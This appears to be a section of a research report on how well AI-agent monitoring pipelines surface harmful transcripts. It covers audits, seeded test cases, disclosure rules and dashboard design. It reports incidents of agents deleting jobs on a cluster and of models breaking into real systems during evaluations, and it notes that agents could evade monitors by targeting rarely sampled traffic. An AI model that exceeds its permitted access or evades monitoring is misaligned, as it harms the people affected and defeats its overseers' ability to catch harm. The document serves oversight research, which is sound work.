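| The queue | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Discarded flags | 999 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Unflagged transcripts | 98,921 | 800 | 0 | 124 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,080 | 64 | | 80 |

The true total is 100. The estimate falls short because an audit of 800 unflagged transcripts usually finds nothing. About one week in seven, the audit finds at least one harmful transcript, and the estimate rises to 204 or more. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 100 over many weeks, but a single week's figure is nearly useless for the unflagged group.

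The monitor's scores can make this audit more efficient. Suppose 12 of the 20 harmful transcripts that the monitor missed are among the 2,000 that scored just below its threshold. If the auditor used 400 of the 800 readings on those 2,000, they would find 2.4 harmful transcripts there on average, each with a weight of five. Even if the auditor guessed wrong and that group contained no harmful transcripts, the weights would still give the correct total on average, although the estimate would be less precise.

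However, every transcript must have some known chance of being read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company for not monitoring some kinds of activity at all. He recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review, no matter how harmless it seems.

Weighting can't make up for transcripts that don't exist. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic didn't log an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents, also unmonitored. One of those deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

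### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded case is a transcript known to be harmful that someone inserts to test whether it reaches the overseer. Seeding avoids the main work of a random audit, which is searching for harmful transcripts.

Suppose a company mixes 50 seeded cases into the traffic that its monitor reads, and 30 of them reach the queue. The estimated end-to-end recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Reviewers spend five extra hours on those 30 cases. Somebody also has to write the 50 transcripts, which could take much longer, but the company can reuse some of them. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many seeded cases.

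If the company records where each seed stopped, it can also tell which filter stopped it. With the example's error rates, the monitor would flag about 40 of the 50 seeds, and the second stage would then discard ten of those.

The overseer can also use seeding to estimate the total number of harmful transcripts. Dividing the queue's 60 real cases by the estimated recall of 60% gives 100, with a range of about 83 to 130. If the number of harmful cases in the queue then falls to 30, the overseer can't tell from the queue alone whether the monitor's recall has halved or the agents have improved. Seeding can distinguish the two, because about 15 of 50 seeds would reach the queue if recall had halved, compared with about 30 if it were unchanged.

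These estimates are accurate only if seeds reach the queue at about the same rate as real harm. If the seeds were more blatant than real harm and 90% of them reached the queue, the overseer would put the total at 67 instead of 100. Anthropic's April report shows how much the choice of test cases matters. One of the company's monitors flagged 96% of the transcripts from an established set of sabotage tests, but only 72% of the reasoning passages Anthropic generated by asking a model to act as if it were misaligned. Neither figure measures the monitor's recall on real misbehaviour, which might be higher or lower than both.

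Reviewers must also be unable to tell the seeds from real cases. A reviewer who spots a test will take more care over it, so the share of seeds judged correctly will be higher than for real cases. Recognition matters less when measuring the share of seeds that reach the queue, because reviewers affect that share only if they help choose or adjust the filters. Engineers can also spoil the measurement by tuning a filter on the seeds they later use to test it. The company needs a private record of which cases are seeds so it can exclude them from its incident counts and tell reviewers before they raise an alarm over an invented attack.

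Airports have used the same idea for years in threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, concluded that airports should pool results over many images before judging any one screener. They also recommended a large image library that represents the items screeners must find.

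Projected images test how well people read scans, but not whether a real weapon would get through the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A company could likewise insert its seeds directly in the queue, which measures only the reviewers, or in the original traffic, where the seeds have to get past every filter as a real case would.

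Seeding has also worked in medicine. Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a clinic's workload, so they could measure how many cancers radiologists missed without finding out which ordinary patients had an undetected cancer.

### Comparing two ways of finding harm

A company can also learn from harm that people discover without the monitor. Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 60% of all the fish.

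Suppose employees report ten harmful transcripts in the week, and six of them are also among the 60 in the overseer's queue. If the ten reports are a fair sample of all harmful transcripts, the queue contains about 60% of the total:

estimated total = harmful cases in the queue × employee reports ÷ cases in both = 60 × 10 ÷ 6 = 100

This costs almost nothing if the company already collects reports. But an estimate from ten reports is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the total of about 72 to 192.

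A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two routes are independent, so that a case is equally likely to be reported whether or not it reached the queue. Obvious cases tend to break this assumption because both routes are more likely to catch them. Suppose half of the 100 harmful transcripts are obvious and half are subtle. The pipeline delivers 45 of the obvious ones and 15 of the subtle ones, while employees notice ten obvious ones and no subtle ones. On average, nine of those ten would be in the queue, so the method would estimate a total of 67 harmful transcripts and an end-to-end recall of 90%, when the true recall is 60%.

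The formula can also overestimate the total. If employees don't bother to report behaviour that they know the monitor has already flagged, few cases will appear on both lists. With an overlap of three, the formula gives a total of 200.

Estimating the obvious and subtle cases separately would help, but only if employees find some of the subtle ones. A random audit is a better second way to find cases, because chance alone decides which transcripts the auditor reads, which makes the audit independent of the monitor. The problem, again, is that it finds so few harmful transcripts.

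Each method is weak where another is stronger, so a company could use them together. Each week it might read 50 discarded flags and plant 12 or 13 seeds, which would take reviewers about ten hours on top of the 13 hours they already spend on the queue. After four weeks it would have read 200 discarded flags and planted 50 seeds, enough for both estimates above if the filters hadn't changed during that time.

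Reading twenty random unflagged transcripts a week would add about three hours. It would almost never turn up the rare harm in the example, but it might reveal a kind of behaviour nobody had thought to seed. If 2% of unflagged transcripts contained that behaviour, an auditor who read 80 over four weeks would have an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, provided they recognised it.

### What developers have published

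GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Anthropic's figures for synthetic attacks covered the monitors' flags but not the later filters. In the running example, a published flag rate of 80% could mean an end-to-end recall of 60% with the original second stage or 6% with the harsher one.

OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is a form of capture–recapture in which the monitor had also flagged every case employees reported. If the monitor and employees detected cases independently, the capture–recapture formula would imply that the monitor had missed nothing. GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious cases, which is a reason to doubt that independence.

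GovAI makes five recommendations.

| What companies should do | What an overseer would learn |
|---|---|
| Report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment | How much activity no monitor reads |
| Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | End-to-end recall on monitored traffic |
| Report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers escalate | How often people recognise harm when they see it |
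| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How long harm can continue |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for | Whether the second and third figures apply to real harm |

The first three figures are most useful together, because harmful activity must be monitored, sent to reviewers, and escalated before anyone acts on it. If a company monitored half of its traffic, sent reviewers 60% of the attacks in that half, and had reviewers who escalated 80% of those, it would act on 24% of all attacks, which is much lower than any of the three figures alone. This assumes that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic.

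The first recommendation may be the cheapest to follow, since a company can count what it monitors without reading it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two gaps in coverage. A pilot assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed both traffic from outside Claude Code and calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Anthropic has since extended its coverage. OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so even perfect recall would have made no difference.

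Anthropic has published a little evidence on the second recommendation. According to its April report, the company put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. This is a proper seeded test, but with only five seeds, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 38% to 96%. The test also may not have covered every step between a flag and a reviewer. The second stage removed 95% of the flags, which would leave 5,000 a week at the more recent rate of 100,000, but only about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Anthropic ran no similar test for its other monitor, and it regularly updated the filters without checking how the changes affected recall. A test result applies only to the version of the filter that was tested, so a company needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the filter.

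The August report had more discouraging figures. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two of the tests. In the running example, losing more than half of the true flags at the second stage would leave end-to-end recall below 40%. Mowshowitz thinks this would probably be tolerable if the losses were random, since recurring dangerous behaviour would still come to light. He worries more that the losses might follow a pattern. An audit of discarded flags could settle this by showing what the lost cases had in common. A pass rate from seeded cases would not reveal a pattern unless the seeds were varied enough to include it.

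### Eleven months without a flag

The lapse in Anthropic's checks on contractor traffic, mentioned earlier, shows that an empty review queue can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The company uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. These classifiers screen people's requests rather than agents' actions, but they flag items for review much as agent monitors do.

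The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the classifiers and the logging of flags on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access in that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Whatever these conversations contained, they produced no flags for anyone to review. Anthropic's February risk report didn't treat the platforms as a source of risk, so the people who wrote it had little reason to wonder why no flags were coming from them.

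Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safety-testing transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

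The empty queue may therefore have given roughly the right impression, but only by luck. Before April 2026, nobody could have known it was right, because the queue would have been just as empty if contractors had misused the models every day. The later search is much better evidence, but it was also filtered. Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92 transcripts that staff read, so their verdicts don't show how much harmful material it missed.

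Seeding five test messages a week on each platform would have cost very little and would probably have exposed this fault in the first week, before most of the 133 million exchanges took place. If the classifiers normally flagged 60% of seeded messages, the chance of their missing five in a row would be about 1%. Such a small test would be much less likely to reveal a gradual decline in recall, so the larger test is still necessary.

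Anthropic concluded that finding this gap made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed, and it revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". This was sensible, because the missing data turned out to mean that activity hadn't been recorded. The discovery gave little evidence that contractors had done anything wrong, but it weakened the case for trusting other sources that seemed to show no problems.

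### The incident that the first search missed

In the other case, Anthropic did search, but its first search was incomplete. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. They were supposed to work in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's ordinary offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations, as its April report acknowledged, so their absence from the queue didn't mean they had gone well. Rep. Casar's office (2026) noted in a letter to the company that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident Anthropic knew of at the time had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months.

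According to Anthropic (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

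The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan, so the scan would have missed it whatever its recall. A random audit of the same transcripts would have missed it too, however large the sample. An auditor therefore has to check that the list of transcripts is complete before drawing a sample, ideally against a separate record such as the billing or computing logs.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

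That second result deserves more weight than the first because the search covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts, and the four known incidents served as a rough test of its recall. But even if those incidents were a fair sample of serious ones, finding all four would be compatible with a recall of only about 50%. They also weren't a fair sample, since the people who designed the search already knew what these incidents looked like. In a separate check, Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed the known incident it considered most concerning.

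A random audit would do little to make the result more certain. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, and if reviewers read 1,000 of them and found no incidents, there could still be more than a million incidents among the rest. Anthropic could learn far more by adding a few dozen varied transcripts of unauthorised access to the 481 million and counting how many the two stages found, preferably using kinds of incident that the designers of the search hadn't seen.

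Searches on this scale are expensive, and a company may have little reason to start one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A company that never looks for hidden cases may therefore have nothing to report.

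## Which disclosure rules keep overseers calibrated?

Overseers are most likely to judge a monitor accurately if they know its end-to-end recall, see a random sample of what the filter discards, and can tell which traffic sources the monitor reads. A description of the filter helps too, but many people won't do the arithmetic needed to use it. No published experiment seems to have tested disclosure rules like these on people who oversee AI monitors, so the case for them rests on laboratory studies, real incidents and calculation.

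### Seven possible rules

In the running example, reviewers already spend about 13 hours a week on the 80 cases in the queue. The table shows what each rule would add.

| Disclosure rule | Mistake it corrects | Extra reviewing time a week |
|---|---|---|
| State the exact filter | Taking the queue's precision for the monitor's | None |
| Show totals at every stage | Thinking harm is common because the queue is full of it | None |
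| Report end-to-end recall with an interval | Assuming the monitor catches nearly everything | 1.3 hours, for about 8 seeded cases |
| Keep a labelled random sample apart from the queue | Judging the filter only by what it lets through | 8.3 hours, for 50 discarded flags |
| Show which sources are live and how much of each the monitor reads | Taking silence for safety | None, if the test is automatic |
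| Mark filter changes on trend lines | Mistaking a change in the filter for a change in the agents | None in most weeks, about 2.5 hours after a change |
| Let someone other than the monitor's owner set or audit the filter | Trusting figures that the owner selected | None for reviewers, but the auditor needs time |

A description of the filter has to be exact to be useful. In the urn experiment, people who knew the rule corrected for it almost perfectly on average, while a warning that some draws were hidden had little or no effect. A notice that "AI triage removes low-value alerts" is a warning of that kind, and a team could truthfully publish it to look open without informing anyone. If the second stage is an AI model, overseers need its measured error rates, because nobody can tell from its prompt how often it will discard a harmful transcript. The company should also calculate the correction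 for its overseers, since many of Enke's participants ignored missing numbers even after passing a quiz on the rule.

Totals make the calculation easier, and a computer can count everything except the confirmed cases automatically. In the example, the totals show that the second stage discarded 999 flags, but not how many of those were harmful. Totals also depend on what the company counts. If it added 900,000 short, harmless exchanges, the confirmed share would fall from 0.06% to 0.006% while the agents did as much damage as before. Separate totals for each source would make the added exchanges visible.

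End-to-end recall is the figure overseers most need, because they can't work it out from the queue. It should be reported with an uncertainty interval, because catching four of five seeds gives a higher recall than catching 30 of 50 but is much weaker evidence. A team can also easily inflate recall by writing seeds that are simple to catch, reusing seeds its engineers have already seen, or publishing only its best month. The company should therefore decide in advance how many seeds to plant, who writes them and when to publish the result.

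The random sample of discarded flags takes the most time, but it helps even overseers who never think about the filter, because they can safely take a random sample at face value, unlike a selected one. In Barron and colleagues' investment game, people came closer to the best strategy when the record included every project.

The company must report this sample separately. On average, one of the 50 discarded flags in the sample is harmful, so if the company combined them with the queue, 61 of the 130 cases would be harmful, or 47%. That matches neither the harmful share of the queue (75%) nor that of the monitor's flags (7.4%).

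The company can report results for each group of cases separately even if reviewers read them mixed together. Reviewers who knew they were reading discarded flags would expect almost all of them to be harmless, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the company shuffled the queue, the discarded flags and the seeds together, half of the 138 cases would be harmful and reviewers couldn't tell which group a case came from. The software could label each case with its group after the reviewer had given a verdict. Real cases would wait a little longer, so urgent ones may have to go first.

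A status light for each source guards against lapses like the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractor platforms produced no flags. Software can run normally while recording nothing, so the light should depend on whether a test case gets through. Each day, an automatic test could send one blatantly harmful transcript through every source and check that the monitor flags it. Recall estimates should exclude these transcripts because they are too easy to catch. The light could still mislead overseers if the monitor read only a small share of a source, so that share should appear next to the light. The list of sources may also be incomplete, but the company can check it against its billing records.

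Unannounced filter changes can make both the trend line and the recall estimate wrong. Suppose the team tightens the second stage at the start of week four, and end-to-end recall falls from 60% to 30%. The number of harmful cases in the queue halves, so the agents seem to have improved. The recall estimate pools four weeks of seeds, so it falls only to about 53%, well within the usual range of 46% to 72%.

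A mark on the trend line shows where the filter changed, so that overseers know not to compare the weeks on either side. The recall estimate should restart there, but one week of ordinary seeding isn't enough for a new one. If four of 12 seeds reached the queue, the interval would run from 14% to 61%. If the company planted 50 at once and 15 reached the queue, it would run from 19% to 44%, which is low enough to show that recall had fallen. The team can also run old confirmed cases through the new filter before switching to it. This takes no reviewing time, but it can't show how the new filter treats harm that the old one missed.

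Companies can undermine this rule by marking so many trivial changes that overseers stop looking, or by describing a large change as maintenance. A better policy is to run a fixed set of test cases after every update and mark any update that changes more than a stated share of the results.

The last rule matters because the monitor's owner usually produces all these figures. In the earlier dashboard example, a team could get overseers to rely on its monitors more than was warranted, and an independent check reduced this overreliance if it was accurate enough. In a real example of outside review, METR's pilot assessment found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring.

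The auditor should draw the sample and write some of the seeds, because a list of cases supplied by the team is also a filtered queue. The auditor also needs the power to make changes. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Independence also introduces a bias, because an auditor who would be blamed for a missed disaster but not for wasted hours might set the filter too loosely for reviewers to keep up.

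### Counts work better than percentages

Suppose an overseer reads that 0.1% of transcripts are harmful and that the monitor flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. Few people could tell from these percentages what share of the flags are right. Counts make this easier. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 80 of those and 999 harmless ones, so 80 of the 1,079 flags are right. Such counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, simplify the calculation because they already reflect how rare harm is.

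In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested this on 60 students at the University of Salzburg. Each student worked on two versions of 15 problems, a week apart. In one, they had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method.

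| What the problem stated | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, recall and false-positive rate | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two figures needed for the answer | 28% | 50% |

Percentages of a group didn't help the way counts did. In a second study, 15 students gave 60 correct answers out of 540 to problems phrased as percentages ("1% of women have breast cancer") and 66 out of 540 to problems phrased as probabilities. So a dashboard that reports "7.4% of flags" probably loses most of the advantage of reporting "80 of 1,079 flags".

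Later research confirms the benefit of natural frequencies but also shows its limits. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* and found that natural frequencies helped on average, though less when both versions of a problem included a diagram. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report average scores from the published meta-analysis of 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

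Natural frequencies also help people closer to real overseers. Managers answered correctly 39% of the time with natural frequencies and 20% with percentages, according to *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which brief training with natural-frequency diagrams made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more logically consistent.

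A monitoring pipeline is more complicated than a single mammogram because a second stage rereads the flags. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, raise the concern that natural frequencies may work less well for a sequence of tests. Some evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks but remains. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, natural frequencies raised medical students' scores by 58 percentage points on one task and by about 30 points on the three others, including two that gave the results of several tests.

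Even with natural frequencies, three quarters of people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem harder, and they suspect people learned to do this in school mathematics. The safest design is therefore to print the answer, such as "about 7 of every 100 flags are harmful", so that overseers have nothing to calculate. These experiments scored calculations, so they are weaker evidence about whether a printed count would change overseers' trust in a monitor.

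### Alarms that state how likely harm is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm also indicates how probable the problem is, for instance with different colours for "possible" and "likely". In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms with people doing a tracking task while watching a set of readings. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

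In a later experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted likelihood alarms more than on-off alarms, acted on them more often, and did better at both their tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data, as a reviewer can by opening the transcript.

The stated likelihood that a monitor's flag is harmful has to account for every filter the flag has passed through. A monitor that was well calibrated across all its flags would assign them an average probability of 7.4%. But after the second stage removes most of the false alarms, the average case in the queue has a 75% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who saw the monitor's original probabilities would greatly underestimate the risk. The company should calculate the likelihood from past verdicts on queue cases with similar scores, and recalculate it whenever the filter changes.

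A more recent study of security alerts offers only limited support because no people took part. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared three displays for analysts who decide which alerts to investigate. It represented each display with a fixed rule and applied the rules to a standard set of network records. The table gives the results for one of the study's two detection models.

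| Display | Rule standing in for the analyst | Attacks missed | False alarms investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | Investigate at 50% or above | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Uncalibrated confidence score | Investigate at 70% or above | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Calibrated score with a recommendation | Investigate at 9% or above | 2,286 | 20,396 |

The 9% threshold comes from assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert is worth investigating if it has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being real. The rule is sensible, but most of the improvement probably comes from the lower threshold. An analyst who investigates everything above 9% will miss fewer attacks than one who waits for 70%, regardless of what the screen shows.

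The third display also labelled some alerts as highly uncertain, and the simulated analyst investigated those even if they fell below the threshold. The label had no effect on the results because it applied only to alerts between 45% and 55%, which were already far above the 9% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study with 25 graduate students and 15 security practitioners but leave it for future work. Their results are therefore evidence about thresholds, not about how people respond to displays.

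### A sample dashboard

The dashboard below applies these rules to the running example, in which reviewers now spend about 23 hours a week. One week's audits and seeds are too few for useful estimates, so the dashboard pools four weeks.

A single sentence at the top reads, "About 60 of every 100 harmful transcripts reach you, so a quiet week may mean that the filters missed more."

| Topic | What the overseer sees | Behind a click |
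|---|---|---|
| Harm that gets through to reviewers | 30 of 50 test cases reached the queue (likely range: 46 to 72 of every 100) | Results by type of harm, the stage that stopped each test case, and who wrote it |
| This week's totals | 100,000 transcripts, 1,079 flags, 80 in the queue, 60 confirmed | Totals for each source, and the number of duplicates |
| Accuracy of the monitor's flags | About 7 of every 100 are harmful (likely range: 6 to 10) | The second stage's error rates and the calculation |
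| Discarded flags | 4 of the 200 checked were harmful, which suggests about 20 a week (likely range: 8 to 50) | The four transcripts and the method of sampling |
| Sources | All six passed today's test, and the monitor reads every transcript | Time of the last test, and the latest comparison with billing records |
| Filter changes | None in the past four weeks | The exact filter, past changes and their measured effects |

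The rate of 7 in 100 is an estimated 80 harmful cases divided by the week's 1,079 flags. Reviewers confirm 60 of these cases in the queue, and an estimated 20 more are among the discarded flags.

With the dashboard, overseers would quickly notice the harsher second stage described earlier, even though it leaves the queue's precision unchanged. About three of 50 test cases would reach the queue, down from 30, and about 14 of the 200 discarded flags would be harmful, up from four.

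It would be less useful against kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test. If the monitor missed every case of such a harm, those cases would appear neither among the discarded flags nor among the seeds, and the recall figure would be too high. The list of harms covered by the seeds is therefore one of the most important details that readers must click to see, and whoever decides whether to keep the monitor should read it.

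### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that more statistics give overseers more to process. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, asked 124 students to solve probability problems. Some students had to remember a string of letters while they worked. Natural frequencies helped students who had nothing to remember and those who only had to recognise the letters later. For students who had to recall the letters, natural frequencies had no statistically significant benefit over probabilities. Each group had only about 20 students, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

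This is a good reason to keep the main page short and separate from the transcripts. Someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor can read it once a week. A reviewer in the middle of a case doesn't need it, and attention theory suggests it could distract them from more useful notes on the case.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers. Many tried to check each answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they asked for more insight into what the AI system could do and how it reached its decisions. This suggests that overseers want such information, but it doesn't show how well they would use it.

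The larger burden is the extra reading, which raises the weekly workload by nearly three quarters. Most of that reading comes from auditing discarded flags. A company with too few reviewers could audit half as many flags each week and save about four hours, but it would then need eight weeks to check 200 flags. The other rules take so little reviewing time that workload is a weak reason to reject them.

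Another objection is that people may ignore a stated reliability figure and trust their own experience. The silence experiment gives this some support, because people seem to have learned more from feedback after each round than from totals at the end. An overseer who has confirmed 60 harmful cases in a week may likewise struggle to believe that the pipeline missed 40 others.

To make the figure part of reviewers' experience, a company could show them all 12 or 13 seeds at the end of each week, including the five or so that never reached them, and the stage that stopped each of those. It should show the successes too, because reviewers who saw only the misses would think the monitor was worse than it is. This is untested for AI monitors, but it would give reviewers the case-by-case feedback that helped people in the silence experiment.

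The most serious objection to publishing a filter is that it could help someone evade the filter. An agent that knew the monitor read only 0.02% of one kind of traffic could do its damage there. Secrecy matters less for random sampling. If the monitor reads a random quarter of all traffic, each harmful act has a 25% chance of being read even if the agent knows the rate.

To keep overseers calibrated, a company could publish its totals and end-to-end recall but show the exact thresholds, prompts and seeds only to overseers and an outside auditor. It would have to store those details where its agents couldn't read them. This compromise conflicts with GovAI's recommendation that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Raising the lowest sampling rates first would reduce the conflict and improve the monitoring. It's unclear how much these details would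 help an agent in practice, so a company should have to explain why a particular detail is dangerous before withholding it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain listed uses and AI built into some regulated products. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company providing such a system must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

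The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what providers must include in their instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy in testing, circumstances that could affect that accuracy, any planned changes to the system and the measures for human oversight.

Neither article mentions filters or requires anyone to report how many harmful cases reach a person. A regulator could argue that overseers can't understand a monitor's limitations without knowing what its filters remove, but that isn't stated in the text. A provider might meet the accuracy requirement by reporting that its monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts, even if only 60% reach the overseer after filtering.

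These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed both dates. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month.

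Even then, the rules may not cover the monitors discussed here. They apply only to high-risk systems, and a developer's internal monitor for its own coding agents isn't clearly one.

The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may also be too weak to correct their beliefs. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of something. The deployer often decides how many cases its staff can read, so a provider could warn those staff about automation bias, as the Act requires, while the deployer's filter hid most of the monitor's mistakes from them.
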